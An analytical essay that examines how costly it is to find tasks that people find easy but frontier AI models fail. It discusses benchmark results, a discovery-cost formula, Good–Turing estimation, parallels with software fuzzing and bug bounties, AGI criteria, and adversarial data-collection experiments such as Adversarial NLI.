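# The cost of finding tasks that people find easy and frontier AI models fail

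## Tasks that people find easy and AI models fail

AI models have very uneven abilities, which researchers call jaggedness. The strongest models write working software and make progress on open problems in mathematics, yet they still fail some tasks that most people finish in under a minute. Measuring jaggedness requires finding such tasks, which takes time and money.

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 20 November 2026) introduces 125 CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Players solve them by clicking and dragging on a web page. In one group of puzzles, the player steps through up to 16 frames of a scene and has to keep track of moving objects or people. Every cue is on the screen and there is no time limit. People solved 94.7% of these puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score of the 16 models compared, solved 52.0%. Across all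 125 puzzles, people solved 94.1%, taking 33.1 seconds on average, and GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%.

Results like this can go out of date within weeks. Ding and colleagues did not test two newer models that were also in the news in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so one of them may do better on these puzzles. GPT-6.2 Astra still fails some easy questions on another benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule). *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released on 24 November, presents this benchmark of 544 elementary questions from Google DeepMind. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, and models from several companies fail it. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it gets all four right on every repeated try. GPT-6.2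 Astra had the top score, passing 92.4% of the families, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

### What counts as easy, and what counts as failing

A *human-easy task* is one that ordinary people without special training solve reliably in a short time, under a stated test. A *verified failure* is a task that the target model (the model the searchers are trying to make fail) gets wrong, and that independent people confirm to be valid and human-easy. *Discovery cost* is the time or money spent per verified failure, including what was spent on attempts that produced none. *Jaggedness* is unevenness in an AI system's abilities, where it does well on some hard tasks and poorly on some easy ones.

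The phrase "under a stated test" is needed because people who build these benchmarks mean at least four different things by "easy". One meaning is that a person needs little time, as with the 33 seconds above. Another is that a large share of people succeed, though the threshold varies widely. People solve 94.1% of the TuringSpace puzzles, while Kelly and colleagues aim only for tasks that a majority of people can complete. A third is that the task needs no special knowledge. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* takes this furthest, restricting its puzzles to abilities that people are born with or pick up very early, which rules out even written English. The weakest meaning is that some untrained people can do the task. At least two people solved every scored task in ARC-AGI-2, the second puzzle set in that series, but the average participant scored 60% (ARC Prize, 2025).

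These tests can give different results for the same question. A puzzle that spread online in early 2026 asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away when you want to wash your car. (You have to drive, since the car needs to be there.) The question takes seconds to read and requires no expertise. *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* (2026) put it to 53 models, and 42 of them chose walking. When each model was run ten times, only five were right every time. The article also reports a paid human comparison, in which 71.5% of 10,000 people chose driving, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The question therefore counts as easy if the test is reading time or special knowledge, but not if nine in ten people must answer correctly. Most models still failed it in May, in a larger retest reported in chorrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II*. Whether it counts as a verified failure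 depends on which test of "easy" the searcher wrote down beforehand.

"Gets wrong" also needs a stated test. Each TuringSpace puzzle is a small program that generates new versions of itself, and the scores cover three versions of each. If errors were random and spread evenly across puzzles, GPT-6 Astra's 74.1% success rate would mean solving all three versions of about 41% of the puzzles (0.741 cubed). It solved all three versions of 58.4%, so its errors are concentrated on particular puzzles. For people, the same calculation predicts 83% and the actual figure is 84.8%, which is about what occasional carelessness would produce.

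Humanity's First Exam documents a different kind of failure, in which models can do a task but don't do it every time. Its top five models answer 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and score 100% on a lenient measure that allows four tries. They average 85.8% when every variant and every repeat has to be right. This inconsistency is a real weakness, especially for anyone who wants to leave a model unattended, but an occasional mistake is presumably much cheaper to find than a puzzle the model always gets wrong. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gives an example of consistent failure. Six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, each tried five times to count tangled loops in a picture, and every attempt was wrong. Three people made no mistakes. The models tested predate GPT-6 Astra, and a newer model may be able to do the task.

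### How a search runs, and where the money goes

Kelly and colleagues first collected social-media posts that showed models making elementary mistakes. They expanded this collection into a pilot set of 500 prompts and sorted the prompts into 23 skills. They then wrote new questions that each tested a single skill and had not previously been public.

Next, the target model answers each candidate question. In May and June 2026, Kelly and colleagues gave each question to a panel of five models, four times per model, and kept it as a candidate if any of the twenty answers was wrong. The panel included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, so a question could pass this step even if the strongest models on the panel always answered it correctly.

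People then check that the task is valid and easy. Humanity's First Exam used three yes-or-no tags for this: whether the task is simple to explain, whether a person can solve it with common sense or perception, and whether a failure by a top model would look absurd. Selecting for absurd failures is slightly odd if the aim is to learn how many failures exist. The searchers keep the candidates that pass every check and drop or rewrite the rest. Kelly and colleagues had 321 questions left at this stage, and the finished exam has 136 families, each built from one of these questions.

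The cost per verified failure follows from these steps. Let $w$ be the cost of writing one candidate, $q$ the cost of running the models on it and $v$ the cost of a human check. Let $f$ be the fooling rate, the share of candidates that the target model gets wrong, and $a$ the share of those that survive the human check. Then

$$\text{discovery cost} = \frac{w+q}{f \cdot a} + \frac{v}{a}$$

Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert questions, gives a rough idea of the sizes of $f$ and $a$. Its questions are not easy for people, but its builders used the same kind of filtering process. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 defeated the models and 2,500 made the final set. Both $f$ and $a$ are therefore roughly 0.19, and each final question required about 28 written candidates and 5 human reviews. If models improved until they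 missed only half as many candidates, the first term, for writing, would double and the second, for review, would not change.

Any of the three prices can be the largest. ARC Prize calculated in 2025 that its human testing cost about $17 a task, while the model runs it listed ranged from under a dollar to around $200 a task. People used to write the tasks themselves, but Ding and colleagues had a model do most of the writing. They took ideas from cognitive tests, everyday activities and brainstorming with a language model, and had Claude Opus 5.5 write the program for each puzzle. People spent their time on review. Claude Sonnet 5.5 played each puzzle once so that the authors could look for shortcuts, then two of the authors played it themselves, and any puzzle with a fault went back for another round. The two authors were not independent testers, though the separate human scores partly make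 up for that. Having models do the writing can lower $w$ sharply without changing how many failures exist.

Google is instead asking the public to write the questions. Kelly (2026), in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, announced a contest alongside the exam. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that it offers $50,000 in merchandise for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with entries open until 15 December. The prize fund alone is a poor measure of what it costs to find such questions. To show that cost, Google would need to publish how many entries proved valid and how many hours the entrants spent, including those who found nothing.

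### Why count the cost when scores already exist

Benchmark scores are plentiful and free to look up, but they cover only tasks that somebody has already found, and developers can train on those tasks or similar ones. Ding and colleagues deliberately trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 worked solutions from their own puzzle generators. Its success rate on fresh versions of the puzzles rose from 1.6% to 33.1%, just above that of Kimi K3, the best open model without this training. The training also helped on seven other benchmarks, so the model had learned something generally useful. But the 33.1% doesn't measure how many other kinds of easy puzzle it still fails.

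The same doubt applies to the largest models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, the newest of the ARC puzzle sets, but did no better than two rivals on Witness, an independent set of puzzles. Training on material similar to ARC-AGI-3 would explain that pattern, but other explanations are possible.

Low model scores don't show how hard the tasks were to find. In *An Exam for Active Observers*, people averaged 96.1% and the best model 10.6%, but that gap doesn't measure how long it took to think up the exam's 17 kinds of task. Such gaps also tend to close. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites GAIA, a set of practical questions from 2023 on which people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins 15%, and describes the human advantage as shrinking benchmark by benchmark ever since. As models near the top score on each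 benchmark, people write another. Discovery cost is meant to capture whether these replacements are getting harder to find, which scores don't measure, and so to give a rough estimate of how plentiful the undiscovered failures still are.

The closest published statement of this idea comes from Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation. He said in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* that human-level AI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with problems that humans can do and AI cannot. His criterion is either met or not met. The cost of finding such problems could be tracked before then, but there is no agreed series of these costs yet.

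### Whether jaggedness is temporary or lasting

Tomas Pueyo, a writer on technology, thinks AI will surpass people even at the tasks it is relatively bad at. Mollick reports his view in *The Shape of AI*: human ability is more or less fixed while AI ability is growing fast, so a model may stay relatively bad at running a vending machine and still end up better at it than any person. Others expect the weaknesses themselves to disappear, because AI systems that can do AI research will be able to fix whatever they are bad at. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, seems to agree, at least by implication. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports that he expects human-level AI in two to three years and lists consistency among the things he wants solved first. This view has some precedent, since language models were obviously weak at mathematics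 until the companies concentrated on it, and then they improved quickly.

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says she expects the unevenness to last a long time. Her main reason is that the training methods behind recent progress need a clear signal of success, which is available in code and mathematics but not in business strategy or planning a child's summer. She adds that some work depends on context nobody can paste into a model, such as which documents are out of date and whom to call about them. She also notes that some settings contain adversaries trying to make the system fail, and that physical work lags behind mental work. She says AI could still eventually beat people at most or all things, and could be very disruptive soon. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers who coined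 the term "jagged frontier" in 2023, also expects jaggedness to last, and points out that current models can't learn permanently from new tasks.

Pueyo and Toner disagree less than they seem to. Pueyo accepts that models may stay lopsided, even though Toner, in turn, accepts that they may eventually surpass people at everything. They disagree about how long the period before that will last and how much it matters. Discovery cost is relevant only to the tasks on which models are still worse than ordinary people. It doesn't measure how uneven a model's abilities are once it surpasses people at everything, even if its lead is much larger in chess than in cooking.

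The searches that could test Toner's argument are also poorly suited to it. A search of the kind described above needs short tasks with answers that a program or a stranger can check, and she would expect developers to fix those tasks first. The TuringSpace generators can produce training data as easily as test questions. University grant administration, one of her own examples, would never qualify for such a search. After trying Anthropic's new model, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its jaggedness "is no longer about simple errors", which makes it harder to describe. This was an impression from use, and two weeks later Humanity's First Exam still found plenty of simple errors in other leading models. But if he is right about the trend, short puzzles could become very expensive to find while the weaknesses Toner has in mind remain.

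## What a rising or flat search cost would imply

Failures on easy tasks become more expensive to find when models have fewer of them, but the cost also depends on who is searching, what tools they have and how strictly people check the results. Because these factors can change from one search to the next, the cost can rise without models improving, or stay flat while they improve.

### The cost of one verified failure

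The formula for discovery cost comes from simple counting. Suppose that searchers write $N$ candidates, at a cost of $w$ each including the model runs. With a fooling rate of $p$, people check $Np$ of them, at $u$ each, and a share $h$ pass. The searchers have then spent $Nw + Npu$ and found $Nph$ verified failures, so

$$\text{discovery cost} = \frac{Nw + Npu}{Nph} = \frac{w + p\,u}{p\,h} = \frac{w}{p\,h} + \frac{u}{h}$$

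Here $p$, $h$ and $u$ replace the earlier $f$, $a$ and $v$.

Suppose, for illustration, that a candidate costs $2 to write and test and a human check costs $6. Real checks can cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, puts human testers' pay at about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. In 2025 ARC Prize thought $2 to $5 a task was probably the lower limit for its puzzles.

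| Case | Writing and testing | Fooling rate | Share passing the human check | Cost per verified failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2.00 | 30% | 60% | $21 |
| The model fails a tenth as often | $2.00 | 3% | 60% | $121 |
| Half as many tasks pass the human check | $2.00 | 30% | 30% | $42 |
| The model fails a tenth as often and writing costs a tenth as much | $0.20 | 3% | 60% | $21 |
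| The model improves but faulty tasks remain | $2.00 | 13.8% | 13% | $157 |

When the model fails a tenth as often, the cost rises less than sixfold, because $10 of the original $21 went on human checks and that amount doesn't change.

Halving the share of tasks that pass the human check doubles the total cost, to $42, with no change in the model. This could easily happen if a benchmark's builders adopted a stricter definition of "easy" that excluded questions like the car-wash puzzle. Two teams using different definitions could write identical questions for the same model and report very different costs.

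A flat search cost can hide real progress if writing candidate tasks gets cheaper. For example, if a language model cuts the cost of each candidate from $2 to 20 cents while the fooling rate falls from 30% to 3%, the two changes cancel exactly and a verified failure still costs $21.

The last row of the table is the least obvious. Some candidates are faulty, because they are ambiguous or have a wrong answer key, and a model will keep failing these however good it becomes. In the starting case, 18 of every 100 candidates are real failures and 12 are faulty. If the model improves until only 1.8 are real failures, the 12 faulty ones remain, so the fooling rate falls only from 30% to 13.8%. That looks like modest progress, but reviewers now reject about seven in every eight tasks they see, and the search cost has risen more than sevenfold. A published fooling rate without the results of the human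 check is therefore weak evidence of how many real failures remain.

Luck also matters more as failures become rare. At a fooling rate of 3%, searchers need about 56 candidates per verified failure on average, with a standard deviation of about 55. A search that ends with ten verified failures estimates the underlying rate only to within about a third, so comparing two small searches a year apart can't reliably detect a 20% change.

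The formula also leaves out set-up costs. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* includes a one-time set-up cost in its budget for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks it. For AI models, the set-up might be a game engine or a system for recruiting testers. If it costs $10,000, it adds $100 to the cost of each failure in a search that finds 100, but only $10 in a search that finds 1,000. The first search in a new format can therefore look expensive even when failures are common.

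### Another failure or a new kind of failure

Once someone knows that a model can't count tangled loops, they can draw another tangle and find another failure with almost no effort, but nobody learns much from it. The cost of finding a new *kind* of failure is more useful for judging whether models are running out of weaknesses.

Ecologists have a similar problem. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) describes a zoologist on an island who records one animal at a time and wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a new species. The standard answer is the Good–Turing estimate:

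$$\text{chance that the next find is of a new kind} \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of verified failures found so far, and $n_1$ is the number that are the only example of their kind. If $n$ is 200 and $n_1$ is 20, the next failure has about a 10% chance of being of a new kind.

The number of kinds found only once can be used to estimate the chance that the next find will be a new kind. If we shuffle the 200 finds, the last one is a new kind only if no other find shares its kind, which is true of 20 of the 200. The next find should have about the same chance of being new, or 10%. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to his colleague I. J. Good, whose account Marcel Böhme repeats in *STADS* (2018).

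The cost of finding a new kind of failure is the cost per failure divided by the chance that a failure is of a new kind. At $21 per failure and a 10% chance, a new kind costs about $210. If the chance drops to 1%, a new kind costs about $2,100, though each failure still costs $21. So a search can keep finding cheap failures long after it has almost stopped finding new kinds.

Slow progress in finding new kinds of task doesn't mean that few remain, since there may be many rare ones. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of Shakespeare's vocabulary. Efron and Thisted treated his known works as a sample and each distinct word as a species. They concluded from the words he used only once or a few times that he probably knew at least 35,000 more that don't appear in his works.

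The estimate is valid only if the finds are independent random draws from the same population, which is not how people look for AI failures. If a contest rejects duplicates, every surviving entry is the only one of its kind and the estimate is 100%. The questions in Humanity's First Exam come in families of four variants, so if each family counts as one kind, no kind appears exactly once and the estimate is 0%. Both figures are meaningless, and a useful estimate would need the raw record of finds from before anyone removed duplicates or added variants.

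The sample also has to be large. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee from McAllester and Ortiz, which holds with probability at least $1-\gamma$:

$$\left|\text{true chance} - \frac{n_1}{n}\right| \le \frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

With 200 finds and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 0.36, so an estimate of 10% is guaranteed only to lie within 36 percentage points of the truth. With 10,000 finds, the margin is about 5 points. The guarantee covers every possible mix of kinds, so the usual error is smaller, but 200 finds is still a small sample. Forecasting further ahead is harder. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the related Good–Toulmin estimate, which predicts how many new kinds further sampling will find, works well until the sample has doubled and can become unstable after that. Two hundred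 finds might therefore support a forecast for the next 200, but probably not for the next 2,000.

Searchers also have to decide what counts as one kind of failure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applies the Good–Turing estimate to short pieces of text, such as the items in a marking scheme, and groups them by how many words they share. With a fine grouping, nearly every item is its own kind, and the estimated chance that the next item will be a new kind stays close to 100%, however large the sample. The same would happen with AI failures if "miscounts tangled loops" and "miscounts tangled ropes" were separate kinds. With a coarse enough grouping, every failure is a "visual error" and the search soon looks finished. Searchers should therefore settle the categories before they start.

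### Why each new bug costs more than the last

Software testers have measured how the cost of finding new bugs grows. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, to learn how many more bugs a tester would find with more machines. They simulated hundreds of machines by speeding up the clock on recorded runs, treating two machines as one working twice as fast. This is optimistic because real machines lose time coordinating.

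Adding machines made finding known bugs much faster. On one set of test programs, 512 machines would need less than a minute to expose the vulnerabilities that a single machine exposed in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new bugs, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of new bugs found.

Böhme and Falk explain this with a simple model. If a random input triggers bug $i$ with probability $r_i$, the expected number of different bugs after $n$ inputs is

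$$S(n) = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - r_i)^n\right]$$

Suppose the most common bug appears in half of all inputs, the next in a quarter, the next in an eighth, and so on. A tester would need about 1,000 inputs to reach the tenth bug and about 2,000 to reach the eleventh. Böhme and Falk simulated a similar spread of common and rare bugs and got results much like their measurements. The exponential pattern depends on that spread and wouldn't hold if every bug were equally likely. New bugs would still get harder to find, because more of the bugs a tester found would be repeats.

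If failures of AI models are also a mixture of a few common kinds and many rare ones, the cost of finding a new kind will rise even if the model never changes, because searchers tend to find the common kinds first. A rising cost is therefore weak evidence of improvement until someone compares it with the cost of the same search on a model left unchanged.

The exponential rise is also specific to one search method. When Böhme and Falk asked other security researchers about their result, Cornelius Aschermann replied that better tools can cut the cost by orders of magnitude. For example, a fuzzer that uses the grammar of a program's input makes more progress with a fraction of the computing. Böhme and Falk agree that testers need smarter fuzzers when the current ones stop finding bugs. Slow periods can also end without a new tool. Partway through a three-month run on one program, libxml2, the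 amount of newly explored code suddenly jumped.

People can also search better. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* reports evidence that teams of human bug-hunters are more effective when they first look broadly across many targets. People can now also use AI to search. In a personal blog post, *Failure got cheap*, lucavauda describes an AI search that found a bug fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 27 years. The search took 1,000 attempts and cost under $20,000 in total, which lucavauda puts at $20 per attempt. If that was the only bug found, finding it cost close to $20,000.

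Better tools don't necessarily exhaust the supply of bugs. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* argues that each improvement clears out the bugs within its reach and exposes others that nobody could find before. As evidence, it cites a decade of automated testing that keeps finding bugs in the same programs, and brokers who are paying more for the best vulnerabilities. AISLE is a security company with a commercial interest in the answer. Still, the price of the hardest finds can go up while ordinary ones get cheaper.

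### Measuring security by the price of a break-in

The price of a flaw can measure a system's quality. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines the "cost to break" a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it, and proposes using rewards to measure it.

Suppose a company offers $5,000 for the first working exploit and somebody claims it. The cost to break is then at most $5,000, because a criminal could have bought the same exploit for that price. The company can find a lower bound by offering a fixed reward for every distinct vulnerability, repairing each one, and continuing until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another vulnerability for less than the reward would have had a reason to report it, so the cost to break is now at least the reward.

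Schechter suggests raising the reward over time, because a company that started with a high reward would overpay for all the easy finds. A tester who can find a flaw cheaply can't wait for a higher reward, because someone else may report it first. The most recent rewards paid are then an estimate of the current cost. A few years later, Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, including Schechter, proposed the expected cost of finding a vulnerability as a first measure of security strength (*Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy*, 2005). This is closer to discovery cost, since the searcher doesn't have to exploit the flaw.

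The same method could work for easy tasks. Someone could offer $10 for a new kind of task that people find easy and a given model fails, then double the offer every week until a valid entry arrives. Repeating this for each major model would produce the missing series of prices. Google's contest can't produce it because its prize fund is fixed.

Schechter's price differs from discovery cost because it is what the cheapest searcher would need to spend, while discovery cost is an average over all searchers. If 100 people each spend an hour worth $20 and together find five verified failures, the average cost is $400 per failure, but one of them may know the model well enough to find a failure every hour for $20. As models improve, the gap between these two numbers could widen, with a few experts still finding failures cheaply and everyone else giving up.

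### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A programmer can usually fix one bug and leave most of the program alone, but an AI developer retrains the model, which might remove a whole family of failures, miss the reported one or create new ones elsewhere. The training that Ding and colleagues tried, for instance, also helped on other benchmarks. Schechter's procedure of repairing each flaw until the reports stop has no close equivalent for AI models. Because retraining changes the population of failures, a Good–Turing estimate for one version of a model may be wrong for the next.

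Success is also easier to recognise in fuzzing, because a crash shows that the fuzzer has found something. A wrong answer from an AI model still needs a human check. Böhme and Falk measured cost only in machines, so their results don't include that kind of work.

Searches also differ in how many errors they count as a failure, since a model can answer the same question correctly nineteen times and wrongly once. This choice can greatly change the fooling rate. If every model had a random 5% chance of error on each try, 64% of questions would pass the filter that Kelly and colleagues used, where one wrong answer in twenty is enough. A searcher who gave one model a single try would see a fooling rate of 5%.

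Human searchers learn as they go and can share what they learn. The fuzzers that Böhme and Falk tested also learn in a limited way, by saving inputs that reach new code and building on them, and the cost still rose exponentially, so the fuzzing results may still be relevant to human search. The more important difference is that people can invent a new format, for example by building a video game instead of writing another text riddle.

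Finally, there is a market for security flaws. AISLE says that a chain of exploits for iOS, Apple's phone software, can be worth $9 million. Nobody pays close to that for an easy question that models fail, such as one about a neon sign. If few people are searching for such questions, an unclaimed reward may only mean that nobody tried.

### What four hypotheses predict

There are at least four plausible explanations for what is happening to AI failures on tasks people find easy. The gap between people and AI may be closing on all kinds of tasks. Developers may be fixing one task format at a time, so that the cost of finding failures drops again whenever someone invents a new format. There may be a permanent supply of failures, so large that fixing some of them makes little difference. Or better searchers and tools may be keeping the cost down while models improve. The table compares what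 each explanation predicts for the cost of finding a new kind of failure, after allowing for the rise that happens even when the model doesn't change.

| Hypothesis | Old formats | New formats | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap closes everywhere | Cost rises | Cost starts higher with each generation of models | Choose formats before trying any model on them |
| Developers patch each format in turn | Cost rises | Cost starts low, then rises as developers train on the format | Compare formats that developers have and haven't trained on |
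| There is a permanent stock of failures | Cost stays level | Cost stays level | Keep the searchers and tools the same and test newer models |
| Better searchers or tools offset better models | Cost stays level or falls | Cost stays level or falls | Use the old tools on the newest model, where the cost should rise |

In old formats, the search cost rises whether the gap is closing everywhere or developers are patching it piece by piece, so only new formats can distinguish the two. ARC-AGI-3 looks like a case of patching, or at least of a reset. ARC Prize (2026) reported at the benchmark's launch in March that people scored 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. By September, GPT-6 Astra was near the top score with one harness. But these scores don't measure how many other formats ARC Prize could have chosen.

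The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a very small-scale example of patching. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, so the strategy didn't transfer even within the same format. Training may transfer better, as it did for Ding and colleagues. The more it transfers, the more patching one format at a time will look like closing the gap everywhere.

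A rising search cost can be hard to see in published benchmarks, because builders usually drop a new format without reporting it if a model solves it at once. Suppose half of all new format ideas defeated the best models in 2024 but only one in twenty does in 2027. The published benchmarks could look equally easy to fill with tasks in both years, even though builders had to try ten times as many ideas, on average, to find a workable format. To make the increase visible, builders would need to report the ideas they abandoned.

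It is also hard to tell whether a flat cost reflects a permanent stock of failures or better tools offsetting improvements in the model. In the first table's example, a verified failure costs $21 today and $21 in two years. Someone could test the two explanations by repeating the later search with today's tools. A cost of $21 would favour the permanent stock, while $121 would mean that the model had improved a lot and that cheaper writing had hidden it. Few benchmark projects have a reason to run this comparison, because it means deliberately using worse tools.

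The idea of a permanent stock has a parallel in computer security. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether software vulnerabilities could be "dense" in the mathematical sense, meaning roughly that there is always another one between any two, and how that would affect the cost of finding them. If AI failures were like this, fixing any number of them would leave just as many. This is harder to believe for tasks that people find easy than for software vulnerabilities, because the tasks have to be short and simple enough for ordinary people, although there are still a great many such tasks.

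A gap that closes for every kind of task would support the view that jaggedness is temporary, at least for short tasks, while a permanent stock of easy tasks that models fail would support the view that it lasts. If developers patch one format at a time, models would stay uneven for as long as people can invent formats faster than developers can train on them. If the search cost stays flat because search tools have improved, that wouldn't settle the dispute, since the models could also be improving quickly. The answer may also differ between kinds of task. Trick questions in text could disappear while failures on moving images remain plentiful.

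### Would running out of tasks mean that AI is general?

In 2025 ARC Prize defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the gap between what is easy for people and what is hard for AI, saying that AI will be general when the gap is zero. Kamradt's similar criterion for AGI is that people can no longer come up with problems that are easy for people but hard for AI. In Scientific American, he adds that AGI hasn't arrived as long as ARC Prize "or humanity in general" can still find problems that people can do and AI can't.

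The converse is easier to defend. If a general system must be able to do everything people can, then one valid counterexample is enough to show that a system isn't general. This standard is very demanding, because a model could outperform people in every job and still fail to qualify because of one unusual puzzle about tangled loops. The standard also depends on whether the problems have to be easy. ARC Prize's written definition refers to tasks that are easy for people, while Kamradt refers to any problem that humans can do, which would include expert work.

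The claim that AI is general once the problems run out needs more support. It can be set out as follows:

1. If an AI system isn't general, there is at least one problem that people can do and it can't.
2. If there is such a problem, people who search hard enough will find one.
3. People have searched hard enough and found none.
4. Therefore, the system is general.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

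Whether a system that isn't general must fail some problem depends on what "general" means. ARC Prize's September 2026 statement defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, a system that learns more slowly than people isn't general, but it might still solve every puzzle people can think of because its training covered so many similar ones. Its weakness would appear only in skills that people take weeks or months to learn. If learning a trade counts as a problem, the premise that such a system must fail some problem is true, but a thorough search would then take months per candidate problem and cost far more than any search for short puzzles.

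Failing to find a problem doesn't prove that none exists, which is an objection to assuming that people would find one if it existed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that when a software test campaign finds no errors, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test will reveal one. This is because the first error would itself be something new, so finding it can't be more likely than finding anything new at all. Enough testing can make the bound very small, but some risk always remains.

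If searchers try 1,000 independent candidates and find no verified AI failures, they can be 95% confident that the rate of verified failures is below about 0.3% per candidate. At $2 per candidate, finding a failure would then cost at least about $670 on average. This result is useful, but much weaker than showing that no failures exist. It also applies only to candidates like the ones they tried, so testing 1,000 word puzzles would reveal very little about failures in video games.

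People may also stop searching. ARC Prize says it is now exploring how to evaluate recursive self-improvement (AI systems that improve themselves) and open-ended innovation for its next generation of benchmarks. Neither is something an untrained person does in a few minutes. ARC Prize may be finding it hard to devise tasks that are easy for people but defeat AI, or it may just have become more interested in other questions. If the most experienced searchers stop looking, new examples will become rarer regardless of what the models can do.

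Another objection is that these searches cover only what a screen can show. Kamradt's examples of human generality include driving a car and riding a bicycle, but the ARC-AGI-3 games are two-dimensional pixel puzzles. ARC Prize accepts the limitation, describing the benchmark as "tightly bounded" in scope and format, with fixed rules and definite goals. Running out of screen tasks that people find easy and AI fails would show at most that AI is general on screens. Leaving out bicycle riding seems reasonable if general intelligence is about thinking rather than balance. That reasoning is less convincing for looking after a toddler or noticing that a colleague is upset, where a person has to think and act in the physical world at the same time.

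Kamradt calls his criterion an "observational definition". On this reading, AGI is just the name for the situation in which people can no longer come up with problems that are easy for them and that AI fails. Nobody is inferring a hidden property called generality from a failed search. This gives him a reply to the worry that a search might miss problems, because his definition doesn't assume that a good search would find any that remain.

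This reply avoids the objection, but it has the awkward consequence that whether a system is AGI depends partly on how inventive people are and how hard they try. A system could become AGI when everyone runs out of ideas and stop being AGI when someone thinks of a new puzzle, without any change to the system. The reply also doesn't cover ARC Prize's other definition, the ability to learn any human skill efficiently. To claim that both definitions pick out the same systems, ARC Prize would again have to assume that people can find the problems that remain.

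ARC Prize has been careful not to treat one exhausted benchmark as the end of the search. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026 as a warning system for AGI. When GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated it five months later, ARC Prize said it was not claiming the model was AGI, and that it had warned at launch against treating saturation as proof of AGI. François Chollet, who created the original puzzles, had taken the same position on OpenAI's earlier o3 model. Willison quotes him as saying that passing ARC-AGI isn't the same as achieving AGI, and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. This is consistent with Kamradt's criterion, which requires people to run out of problems altogether.

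The observational definition would be more useful with a stated budget. A panel could agree in advance on the formats, the searchers, the test of "easy" and the amount to spend, and then report whether they found a verified case of a model failing an easy task. Other people could repeat that search, which they can't do with a general claim that nobody can think of such a task. Someone would still have to choose the budget, and a $1 million search might find a failure that a $100,000 search missed.

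## Experiments in which people were paid to fool a model

Since at least 2019, researchers have paid people to look for items that a model gets wrong, usually to get better training data. This is called adversarial data collection. A worker writes an item, such as a question about a short passage, sees almost at once whether the target model gets it right, and usually tries again if it does. Other workers check the failures. The researchers record how often writers fool the model, and sometimes how long they take, so these experiments measure most of what goes into discovery cost.

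These experiments date from 2019 to 2024. The models were far weaker than today's, and no experiment followed a frontier model from round to round, so the numbers are a poor guide to how hard it is to find failures now. The experiments are still useful for learning how the measured difficulty changes with different searchers, materials or tools.

### Three rounds against improving models

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of an experiment on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Each worker received a passage and a label, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would misclassify. In one passage, a goose ran onto a rugby pitch and the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which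 follows from the passage, but the model misclassified the statement.

At least two other workers had to confirm each failure. After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a new target model on the data collected so far.

| Round | Model wrong, before checking | Model wrong, after checking | Mean tries per verified failure | Mean time per verified failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
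| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3, all passages | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 | 337 seconds |

From the first round to the second, the verified rate fell by more than half and the mean time per failure rose from 3.3 minutes to 5.9. The overall rate rose slightly in the third round because Nie and colleagues added passages from news, fiction, debates and other sources. On Wikipedia passages, which they used in all three rounds, the rate kept falling as the model improved.

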